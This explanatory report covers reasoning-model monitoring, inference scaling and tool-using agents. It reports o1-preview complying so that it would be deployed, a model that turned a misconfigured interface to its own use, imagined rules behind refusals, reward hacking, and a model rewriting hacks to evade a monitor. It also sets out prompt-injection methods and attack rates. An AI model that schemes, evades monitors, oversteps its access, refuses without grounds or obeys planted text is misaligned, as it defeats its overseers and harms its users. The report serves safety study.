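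The monitor's 92 per cent accuracy cannot apply to ordinary honest answers, because wrongly flagging 8 per cent of them would have produced more than 8,000 flags, not 811. Either most of its mistakes were deceptions it missed, or the small test set was harder than normal use. A more basic problem is that much of the evidence for deception came from the reasoning. If o1-preview had invented references without first writing that it could not look them up, the monitor would have had much less evidence, and the measured deception rate would have been lower.

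In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) reported that the monitor had flagged only 180 answers from the full version of o1, or 0.17 per cent. About half of these were refusals based on rules the model had imagined, such as a rule against helping with a university application. The full o1 may have been more honest than o1-preview, or it may have written less about what it was doing. OpenAI had checked the monitor's accuracy only on answers from o1-preview, so it is unclear from these figures which explanation is right.

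Apollo Research tested o1-preview for scheming, which it defines as gaming one's overseers to reach a goal. It gave the model a goal, then let it find a file showing that its developers wanted something else. In one version, the model also found evidence that the developers would deploy it only if it complied with their goal. The model sometimes complied for that reason, writing "I need to ensure that I am deployed", after which it could return to its own goal. Apollo judged the model incapable of catastrophic harm through scheming, but said its tests could not rule this out. It recommended monitoring the reasoning of models used for high-stakes work such as automated AI research, partly so that the monitoring would be ready for more capable models.

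In a hacking exercise, o1-preview had to break into a program on another machine, but a bug had kept the target from starting. The model scanned the network and found an open, badly configured control interface for the test machines. It used the interface to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the secret text it was supposed to steal. OpenAI called this benign, but also an example of a model gathering extra resources when its goal was impossible. OpenAI also reported that better reasoning had made reward hacking more frequent.

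Outside evaluators had little time to test OpenAI's o1 models. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August and the later version on 3 September, and finished testing on 9 September. It could not put a confident upper limit on the models' abilities. The final model may not have existed much earlier, but OpenAI had known for at least ten months that a model of this kind was coming.

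OpenAI also had rules that could stop a release over risks from cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set no minimum standard for how well the reasoning reflected the model's thinking, which OpenAI called "an open research question". It was wary that the reasoning might not be fully readable and faithful "in the future or even now".

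### Hints, penalties and an appeal

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the written reasoning of reasoning models can be trusted. They added hints about the answer to questions, for example by telling the model what a professor thought. In cases where a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning usually left out the hint's influence, both for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Training models to reason had not removed the problem that Turpin and colleagues found in 2023.

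A developer who reads something alarming in a model's reasoning might want to penalise the model for it. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating could learn to leave its intention out of its reasoning and cheat anyway. The developer would then see cleaner reasoning and might conclude that the cheating had stopped.

In a later experiment on such evasion, Anthropic researchers took records of reward hacking that their training monitor reliably caught and had the model Claude Mythos Preview rewrite them to look less suspicious. The model got none of the hacks below the threshold for a severe warning in one attempt, but it succeeded with about 40 per cent of them when it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds. Training gives a model far more than 50 attempts, which is why Anthropic avoids using such monitors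 as a reward.

In July 2025, researchers from several companies and institutes, including OpenAI and Anthropic, called readable reasoning a unique but possibly fragile opportunity for safety (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). They asked developers to consider how each design decision would affect that readability, and to keep using other safety methods, because reading the reasoning, like those methods, misses some misbehaviour.

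In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a score for how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The score, described in *Monitoring Monitorability*, is based on three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers change something in the prompt, as Turpin and colleagues did, and check whether the monitor can detect the effect. A process test checks whether the monitor can tell how the model reached its answer, and an outcome-property test checks whether it can identify some feature of the result, such as whether it is harmful. They found that monitoring the reasoning of current models was effective for detecting misbehaviour.

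### What a model has to write down

Models often leave out what influenced them, yet monitors that read their reasoning work well. Anthropic suggested a way to reconcile these seemingly conflicting results in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. A language model produces each token (a word or part of a word) in one pass through its network, which allows only a limited number of successive steps. If a calculation needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. A model can therefore leave a short thought out of its written reasoning much more easily than a long plan.

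Anthropic supported this with two observations. First, the model did just as well on maths problems when researchers replaced its working with a paraphrase, so it had not hidden useful information in the exact wording. Second, replacing the reasoning with filler such as "1 2 3" repeated many times helped recent Claude models slightly, which means they can do some work that does not appear in the text. But the filler carries no intermediate results, so the models can only do many small calculations in parallel.

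Anthropic therefore has "little confidence" that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning, and it does not treat the text as a generally reliable way to detect harmful intentions. However, it expects Mythos Preview to be much worse at complex tasks when it has to do them covertly. This justifies only limited trust in the written reasoning, because Anthropic concedes that quietly underperforming on a test may not take many steps. Noticing a test does not take many steps either. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools, which examine the network's internal activity, showed that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29 per cent of behavioural test transcripts without writing so.

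### Training that touched the reasoning by mistake

Developers who rely on the reasoning have to keep it away from whatever scores the model in training. In the same report, Anthropic admitted that a technical error had given the reward code access to the reasoning in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, all of them in computer use, office work and some science and engineering problems. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how the models reason, but thought it had plausibly made Mythos Preview somewhat better at keeping secrets.

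This was not the first such incident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought) lists a separate, much smaller error with Opus 4.6, and an earlier exposure with Opus 4 that seems to have come from unclear priorities. Redwood Research thinks that checking 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the main error. The arithmetic supports this. If 8 per cent of episodes were affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92^100). The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same check would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

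To catch rare errors, a developer can change only the reasoning in a recorded episode and check whether the score changes. Redwood Research guesses that a fairly reliable system of checks would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It also points out that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its safety case, and so had less reason to protect it than to protect other safeguards.

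In that article Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI then built an automatic detector, scanned its past training runs and found that it had made the mistake too. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's account of what happened. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders that could see the reasoning had scored 1.5 per cent of the training attempts. OpenAI argued that the damage was probably small, because seeing the reasoning had not measurably changed the graders' scores and the monitorability score had stayed about the same.

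The reviewer mostly agreed, saying that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra worry. The rest came from possibilities that the evidence could not rule out. For example, the model might have mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader might have marked it down only in those. They would make up 15 in a million attempts over the whole run (the reviewer wrote 150, apparently by mistake). The effect would be too small to show up in the average scores, but in a very large training run it might still teach the model to stop mentioning the wish. The reviewer put the chance that the model had learned to hide anything of this kind at perhaps 3 per cent.

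To judge that risk better, an outsider would need to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, but the company keeps the amount secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer wrote that a reader who did not trust OpenAI to report the evidence fairly would find its case "absolutely not convincing".

Preventing such accidents may not be enough. Developers train new models partly on the output of older ones, so a habit of leaving things out can pass from one generation to the next. Training on final answers can also affect the reasoning, because a model does not always treat the two as different kinds of writing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that training on final answers is a bigger reason than the accidents why Claude models are less open in their reasoning than OpenAI's.

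### A safety gain that few had planned for

OpenAI's researchers had long wanted to monitor what goes on inside a model. According to the o1 card, before o1 they had only the model's internal activity to work with, "large blocks of illegible numbers" from which they could extract simple concepts. Readable reasoning then came as a by-product of a project whose funders wanted models to be better at hard problems. Lanham had proposed using such text for safety two years earlier, and Brown told Latent Space that safety researchers had contacted him after his Diplomacy program came out in 2022, because its explicit plans made it easy to steer.

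OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Without the reasoning, OpenAI would have had more trouble telling an invented reference from an honest mistake, and Apollo would have seen o1-preview comply without learning why. Most surprises from a successful bet are new risks, but a safety team that looks only for risks would miss opportunities like this one.

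The benefit goes mainly to the developer. OpenAI shows ChatGPT users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, partly for competitive reasons, and Brown compared this to keeping a model's weights secret. Outsiders can rarely check whether the full text matches what the model does.

The table dates two of the risks. First use is the public release of o1-preview in September 2024.

| Risk as worded | Warning date | Readiness date | Lead time | Readiness gap |
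|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning omits the real cause of an answer | May 2023 | December 2025 at the earliest: OpenAI's monitorability tests | 16 months | At least 15 months |
| Penalising the reasoning teaches a model to hide its intentions | March 2025 at the latest | 2026: OpenAI's automatic check for exposed reasoning | −6 months at worst | At least 16 months |

Both readiness dates are generous, because a monitorability score cannot stop a release by itself and an automatic check at OpenAI does not cover other developers' models.

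The opportunity to monitor models' reasoning may also be shrinking. In March 2026, OpenAI found that its models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which it considered reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published that November, reports less reassuring results. Models that are better at predicting text, or that have certain design changes, can solve more problems without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI says these measures are imperfect, but it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers had already complained in September that OpenAI's model Astra does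 less of its reasoning in visible text.

Some researchers are trying to reverse the trend by training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage that rewards a model if its reasoning is informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information, which for a prompt x, reasoning c and output y is the average of

ln[P(y | x, c) / P(y | x)]

If an output has a probability of 0.2 given the prompt alone and 0.8 given the prompt and the reasoning, that case contributes ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The method needs no monitor, so the model does not learn to evade one. It improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. In models whose reasoning they had not degraded, it made unsafe answers easier to predict.

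Predicting an answer is still easier than explaining it. In the experiment by Turpin and colleagues, a confident argument for option (A) would have scored well on this measure because it predicted the answer almost perfectly, even if it never mentioned the pattern that caused that answer.

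## Reasoning models: longer thinking and rapid imitation

A reasoning model uses compute for every step it writes, and whoever runs the model decides how many steps to allow. A developer may test a model with little compute and then sell it to customers who use far more, so the test can miss what the model will do for them. The release of o1-preview also showed other companies that the method worked. About 130 days later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with weights anyone could download.

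### Ability as a curve

Evaluators can plot a model's score against the resources it uses. METR (2026) uses the share of tasks completed as the score and money as the resource, though time or tokens would also work. METR usually draws the curve as flattening more sharply for AI agents than for people, which it thinks is accurate for most tasks today.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a simple pattern for hacking tasks in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). Each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As a formula:

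success(t) = s₀ + g · log₁₀(t / t₀)

Here t is the budget, s₀ is the success rate at a starting budget t₀, and g is the gain from a tenfold increase. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. The success rate rises by 25 percentage points as the budget grows 25-fold, and log₁₀ 25 is about 1.4, so g is 25/1.4, or about 18 points.

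Suppose a developer considers a success rate of 20 per cent on these tasks dangerous. It tests this model with 2 million tokens per attempt, gets 5 per cent and releases it. A customer who runs the same weights on the same tasks with 20 million tokens per attempt gets 5 + 18 = 23 per cent. The model reaches the 20 per cent threshold at about 14 million tokens.

The customer could also spend the 20 million tokens on ten separate attempts of 2 million each. If the model has a one-in-twenty chance on every task, at least one of the ten attempts will succeed about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^10). But if it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, ten attempts will still solve only 5 per cent of tasks. Testers therefore have to repeat each task several times to learn which case a 5 per cent score reflects. Extra attempts help only if the customer can recognise the successful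 one, which is easy with a stolen password and harder with a medical opinion.

### What larger budgets revealed

For the March study, AISI and the security firm Irregular tested models released through November 2025 on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can't fit 50 million tokens in its context window, so both groups used software that condensed the earlier parts of an attempt.

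The newer models gained more than older ones from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warned that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely and could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software.

The extra testing was cheap. An attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model, which is little for a company that trains such models. But harder tasks will need larger budgets and more repeats.

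AISI also built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this network. With 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular skill from the person running the model. The best single run at any budget completed 22 steps. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, later models finished the whole attack, but only with at least 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks.

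To find out whether hacking might be a special case, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models in the same way on five public benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, it was told whether each answer was right (or, on the medical benchmark, the answer's score). In the other half, it was told only that its answer had been saved. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the largest in common use to the largest the researchers tried.

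| Benchmark | Common budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
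| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on software look small because testers already allow large token budgets there. AISI, which starts from 1 million tokens instead, reports an improvement of about 25 per cent on the same two software benchmarks. On HealthBench, by contrast, over 600 times the usual budget produced almost no improvement. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

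McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right. On most of the benchmarks, scores fell when they counted only the first or last answer. Accepting any right answer is reasonable for a hacker, who can try each answer on the target, but it overstates the model's performance for a user who needs one reliable answer.

McFadyen and colleagues found that replacing one long attempt with several short ones, as a tester might do to save money, works less well for newer models. When they divided the same total budget among ten attempts, three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath than with a single long attempt. Newer models were better mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They used fewer tokens on only some benchmarks.

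Testing with a fixed token budget therefore underestimates newer models more than older ones, and it also distorts forecasts. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of hacking task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models from the past year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated from small-budget tests that horizons double every 4.7 months. A trend 60 per cent steeper would double them about every three months, so a safety team that planned for 4.7 months would prepare too late.

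Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work. A limited token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including the complete attacks that worry safety teams most.

### Laws that count training operations

Legislators had assumed that training fixes what a model can do. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that the European Union's AI Act puts models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in its systemic-risk tier, and that a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Training compute is convenient for regulators because a developer can count it before anyone uses the model, and it does not change with use.

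The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that longer thinking could break this approach. He offered a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

If a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, used 10,000 times as much inference compute, the rule implies that it would perform as if it had been trained with 10^26.8 operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), about 60 times the threshold. Ord acknowledged that many methods stop helping long before a 10,000-fold increase, but OpenAI had already shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. He thought that adding inference to the legal threshold would not solve the problem neatly, because regulators would then have to judge how people use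 a model as well as the model itself.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) defends the thresholds with benchmark data. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the analysis during a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that proposes an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. For every half-year of model releases he examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget, so a developer who wants the best results still needs a large training run.

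Ord and Ruiloba Portilla give nearly the same exchange rate between training and inference. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that using one order of magnitude less training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. Each order of magnitude of inference therefore replaces about 0.71 (1/1.4) orders of magnitude of training, almost exactly Ord's figure. Ruiloba Portilla's example suggests that avoiding the threshold takes even less extra inference. On a set of hard science questions, models in the lower training band needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that models with ten times the training compute reached with 111,300. That is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, whereas he gives 1.4.

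They disagree about how far extra thinking can substitute for training compute. Ruiloba Portilla's best evidence comes from two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, and on a scientific programming benchmark it gained about five times as much from each extra token. If small models get little from extra thinking on hard tasks, nobody can make a small model dangerous just by giving it more tokens. In AISI's hacking tests, many scores were still rising at the largest budgets, but this doesn't refute the argument because AISI tested leading models. The thresholds therefore miss some capable models but are still useful to a regulator.

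Ord's second concern was that a developer can let a model think for a long time, keep its best solutions and train a new model to produce them directly. DeepMind improved its Go program AlphaGo Zero by repeating such a cycle. If this works for language models, an ability that needs a huge computing budget in one model may need only a small one in its successor. Expensive tests would then be useful even when no customer could afford to run the model at that budget, because they would show what later models may be able to do with much less computation. Ruiloba Portilla found that the conditions for such a cycle exist, but he could not tell from public data whether companies are running it.

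### The warnings and the companies' rules

Some early writers were fairly optimistic. Ryan Kidd's *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (January 2025) called the shift to inference scaling "weakly positive" for safety. Running o3 at full strength cost about $3,000 per task on one puzzle benchmark, so Kidd expected that terrorists who stole such a model would struggle to pay to use it much. He also argued that rewarding good chains of thought was safer than rewarding results, but withdrew that argument in an edit after a reader's comment. Ord likewise thought high running costs would make open-weight models less dangerous.

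High cost is a weak safeguard because costs fall quickly. Kidd himself said they fall about tenfold a year, which would bring a $3,000 task down to $30 in two years. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks falls 73-fold a year, though his estimates vary enormously with the method. At that rate, the task would cost about $41 after one year and less than a dollar after two.

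Test budgets were a more central concern for Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who had expected language models to need at least a decade to learn to reason, than for Kidd or Ord. In *The Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown proposed that evaluators publish curves of performance against compute and that companies update their safety frameworks to account for realistic use with a lot of compute.

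By the summer of 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had written an inference budget into the main text of its framework. OpenAI had come fairly close before Brown's talks. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promises to test models with the "highest-capability tier of system settings" and to treat any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. The framework does not state how many tokens or dollars a test should use, and the setting alone does not fix the budget, because a customer can choose the highest setting and then run the model for a week. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but it did not mention test budgets. It was still using the framework when it published *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

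Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) accounts for cost in two places. One threshold for automated AI research is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than about five times the cost. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars to spend. At $10 a run, one million dollars would pay for 100,000 attempts of the kind AISI made. Anthropic does not specify how much of the team's budget its testers should match.

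In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI say they think that finding the absolute limit of a model's ability is becoming impractical. They suggest that developers instead ask what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. Testers would then have a budget for each threat, large for a state and small for a lone criminal.

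Companies may be doing more than their rules require. AISI says that leading developers, which it does not name, are supporting better evaluation and reporting of this kind, but a company can drop a practice with less public notice than a published rule.

The table dates two of the risks, with the public release of o1-preview in September 2024 as first use.

| Risk as worded | Warning date | Readiness date | Lead time | Readiness gap |
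|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws based on training compute miss models that gain ability by thinking longer | February 2025 at the latest | None by mid-2026 | −5 months at worst | At least 21 months |
| One round of tests understates what users can get from a model | April 2025 at the latest | No stated test budget in OpenAI's framework by September 2026 | −7 months at worst | At least 23 months |

The first warning date could be earlier, because Ord cites studies from 2021 and 2023 that measured how inference compute can replace training compute. The 2023 study appeared the year before the EU adopted its AI Act, so legislators could have known that the two kinds of compute were partly interchangeable. The warning in the second row comes from OpenAI's framework and is broader than Brown's because it also covers better software around the model.

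### DeepSeek-R1 and the speed of imitation

Before o1-preview came out, a competitor that wanted to build a reasoning model had to make the same unlikely bet as OpenAI. Afterwards, it knew the bet could succeed, even though OpenAI kept the training details secret. A commenter on Kidd's post said R1 cost about a twentieth as much to use as o1.

R1 also gave regulators a real example of the problem Ord described a few weeks later. DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and it matched OpenAI's reported performance for o1, according to Caparelli Piochi. This shows that a model below the threshold can equal a leading one, though the comparison doesn't separate the effects of longer thinking and more efficient training.

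DeepSeek gave up control of R1 when it published the weights, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. With a reasoning model, that includes control over how long the model thinks about a question. Caparelli Piochi wants developers to declare the largest reasoning budget that customers can set, and regulators to require tests at that budget. With open-weight models, the user sets the limit, so the proposal can go no further than a disclosure in the model's documentation.

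Publication also helped safety researchers. Outsiders could read R1's full chain of thought, and Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic included the model in their 2025 experiment with hints. But DeepSeek had already released the weights, so it could not withdraw the model no matter what these tests found.

The open-weight reasoning model R1 appeared about four months after its closed rival, o1-preview. One case does not establish a usual lag, but if an open-weight model followed a dangerous closed model as quickly, defenders would have about four months before anyone could download something similar.

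They might have even less time against an attacker who is willing to pay for more tokens. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, a later open-weight model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, a result that would not have shown up in a comparison at equal token budgets.

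## Agents that use tools

The models were working as agents in the hacking tests where longer thinking helped so much. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out what the model writes, so it can search the web, run a program or fill in a form. Unlike a chatbot's mistake, an agent's mistake can reach other people's computers before anyone has read it or chosen to act on it.

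### How a model that writes text can act

To turn a language model into an agent, a developer gives it a list of commands and a program that can run them. When the model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then uses the longer input to write its next command. This repeats until the model writes a command that means it has finished, or until the loop reaches a limit.

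*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple early agent, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web. It could use ten commands, including ones to search, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage and go back. Anything else it wrote while browsing had no effect. If someone asked why certain words count as bad, the model wrote a search query, the program sent it to Bing, and the results page appeared in the model's input. The model could then follow a link, quote a passage and go back for more. In tests it could take at most 100 actions before writing an answer from the passages it had quoted.

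Newer agents have more powerful commands. Some run programs, and others look at screenshots and then click and type, but the loop is the same.

### Universe, and why reading had to come first

OpenAI had tried to build computer-using agents five years before WebGPT. On 5 December 2016 it launched Universe, a collection of about a thousand games, websites and other programs in which agents could practise. Agents would use a computer as a person does, by "looking at screen pixels and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse", according to the announcement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's OpenAI unveils new virtual playground to train computers*. Agents would learn by reinforcement, for example from a reward for finishing a game level.

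MIT Technology Review reported that Ilya Sutskever expected fundamental advances from OpenAI's Universe platform. Clark (2016), in *Import AI*, took the time OpenAI had spent on Universe as a sign that environments and computing power would now matter more than fixed datasets.

Universe did not lead to a useful agent, and OpenAI dropped it. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the project, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that it had come far too early, because an agent that presses keys at random hardly ever earns a reward to learn from. If a task takes five correct clicks and the screen offers 20 places to click each time, random clicking succeeds about once in 3.2 million attempts (20^5), and the agent learns nothing until its first success.

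WebGPT avoided this problem because GPT-3 could already read. Nakano and colleagues trained it on about 6,000 examples of people using the browser, then used 21,500 comparisons between answers to train and test a reward model. People preferred the best version's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69 per cent of the time. The bet on agents, like the bet on reasoning, could succeed only after the bet on scaling had succeeded. OpenAI had this evidence by December 2021, 15 months before it connected ChatGPT to outside tools.

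Nakano and colleagues also considered the risks of giving a model live access to the web. If WebGPT could fill in forms, they wrote, it could edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit as a reliable source. If the model discovered this trick on its own during training, reinforcement learning would probably make it more common. They thought the risk from WebGPT itself was very low because it could only send searches and follow existing links. But they argued that developers should need stronger evidence of safety before giving more capable models web access, even during training. They did not discuss the possibility that a web page might contain instructions written for the model.

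### Instructions and data in one channel

The central security problem of agents is prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text it was only meant to read for an instruction. The model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a web page as one long sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part came from and train the model to obey some parts and only read others. Because obeying the right part is a learned habit, the model can still mistake text on a page for an instruction.

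A single line of text on a web page can change a chatbot's output. In March 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan added a line to his own page asking Microsoft's Bing chatbot to include the word "cow" in its output. When he asked the chatbot about himself, its answer included the word. An attacker could ask for something harmful, and an agent with access to email or a bank account could respond by sending messages or transferring money.

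In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that a user could make GPT-3 drop its developer's instructions by typing new ones. The same month, the programmer Simon Willison named this prompt injection, after SQL injection, in which a database runs text that a visitor typed into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no separate channel for data.

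In Goodside's examples, the user was the attacker, and the chatbot mostly misbehaved towards him. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect injection, in which the attacker leaves text where somebody else's model will read it. They demonstrated it on the Bing chatbot, but Microsoft had opened that product to some of the public about two weeks earlier, so the warning came slightly too late for it.

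### What the companies admitted at launch

OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins on 23 March 2023, a month after Greshake's paper. Plugins let ChatGPT call outside services, for example to order groceries. OpenAI admitted in the announcement that its testers had found ways to use plugins for prompt injection and for sending fraudulent email if they were released without safeguards. It first gave plugins to a small group of users. OpenAI's own browsing plugin could fetch pages but not submit forms, which kept it close to WebGPT's limits, and its plugin for running code had no internet access. Plugins from other companies could do more. By the end of May, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown that a web page opened with one plugin could get ChatGPT to use another that the user had switched on.

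On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, which let Claude operate a whole desktop from screenshots, as Universe's agents were supposed to. Anthropic warned that Claude would sometimes follow commands on a page or in an image even when they conflicted with the user's instructions. It advised customers to run Claude on an isolated virtual machine, keep passwords away from it, limit which sites it could visit and have a person confirm important actions. The advice was sensible but left much of the protection to the customer. Anthropic argued that it was better to release the ability while models were still fairly weak, so that people could learn about the problems before the stakes rose.

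OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to American subscribers who paid $200 a month. OpenAI reported that the model behind it completed 38.1 per cent of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. The previous best was 22.0 per cent, and people manage 72.4 per cent. Operator asked the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as entering login details.

Operator's launch document also reported tests of prompt injection. In 31 test scenarios, the model followed injected instructions 62 per cent of the time without defences, 47 per cent when its prompt warned about them, and 23 per cent after further training. OpenAI added a second model that watched the screen for suspicious content and paused the task. This monitor caught 99 per cent of 77 attempts. OpenAI had therefore built a real test by launch day, but it did not say what attack success rate would have made it call off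 the launch.

### How far the defences have come

Attack success rates have fallen since then. When Anthropic began a trial of Claude as a browser extension in August 2025, attacks succeeded in 23.6 per cent of its tests without new defences and in 11.2 per cent with them. In November it reported a rate of about 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Anthropic said that 1 per cent was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

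A single success rate can mislead, because an attacker may try more than once. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded about 5 per cent of the time with one attempt, about 34 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of the hundred would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. The model therefore seems to resist some attacks however often they are repeated, while others soon succeed.

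An agent's vulnerability to attack also depends on the kind of work it does, so a good result in one setting doesn't show that the problem is solved. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model used a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded about 18 per cent of the time. With safeguards, 57 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

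Most published defences also look better than they are, because their inventors tested them against existing attacks. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve defences, adapting the attack to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

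Another approach is to assume that the model can be fooled and limit the harm that can follow. In a design called CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in March 2025, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a program. A second model reads the untrusted pages but cannot give commands. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any transfer the rules forbid. A hostile page can still supply false information, such as a wrong price, but it cannot add a step to the plan. The design completed 77 per cent of tasks on a standard benchmark, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. It suits tasks that a model can plan in advance better than tasks where it has to read a page before it can plan the next step.

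OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the same month that the problem may never be eliminated, and advised organisations to limit the damage instead. The companies are honest about this, but they are selling agents with a known flaw that they do not expect to remove.

### Agents that overstep without an attacker

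Most of the security warnings in the launch documents were about attackers. Nakano and colleagues had described a different risk in 2021, that an agent could find an unintended way to finish its task even with no attacker involved.

When an agent uses a tool in a way its user did not expect, the result is often harmless. Willison asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to find a bug and left his desk. When he came back, it was opening Firefox and then Safari to look at the faulty page, although he had not told it to use a browser and did not think it could. Many users would be pleased with this, and it is hard to write a rule that forbids it without making the agent less useful.

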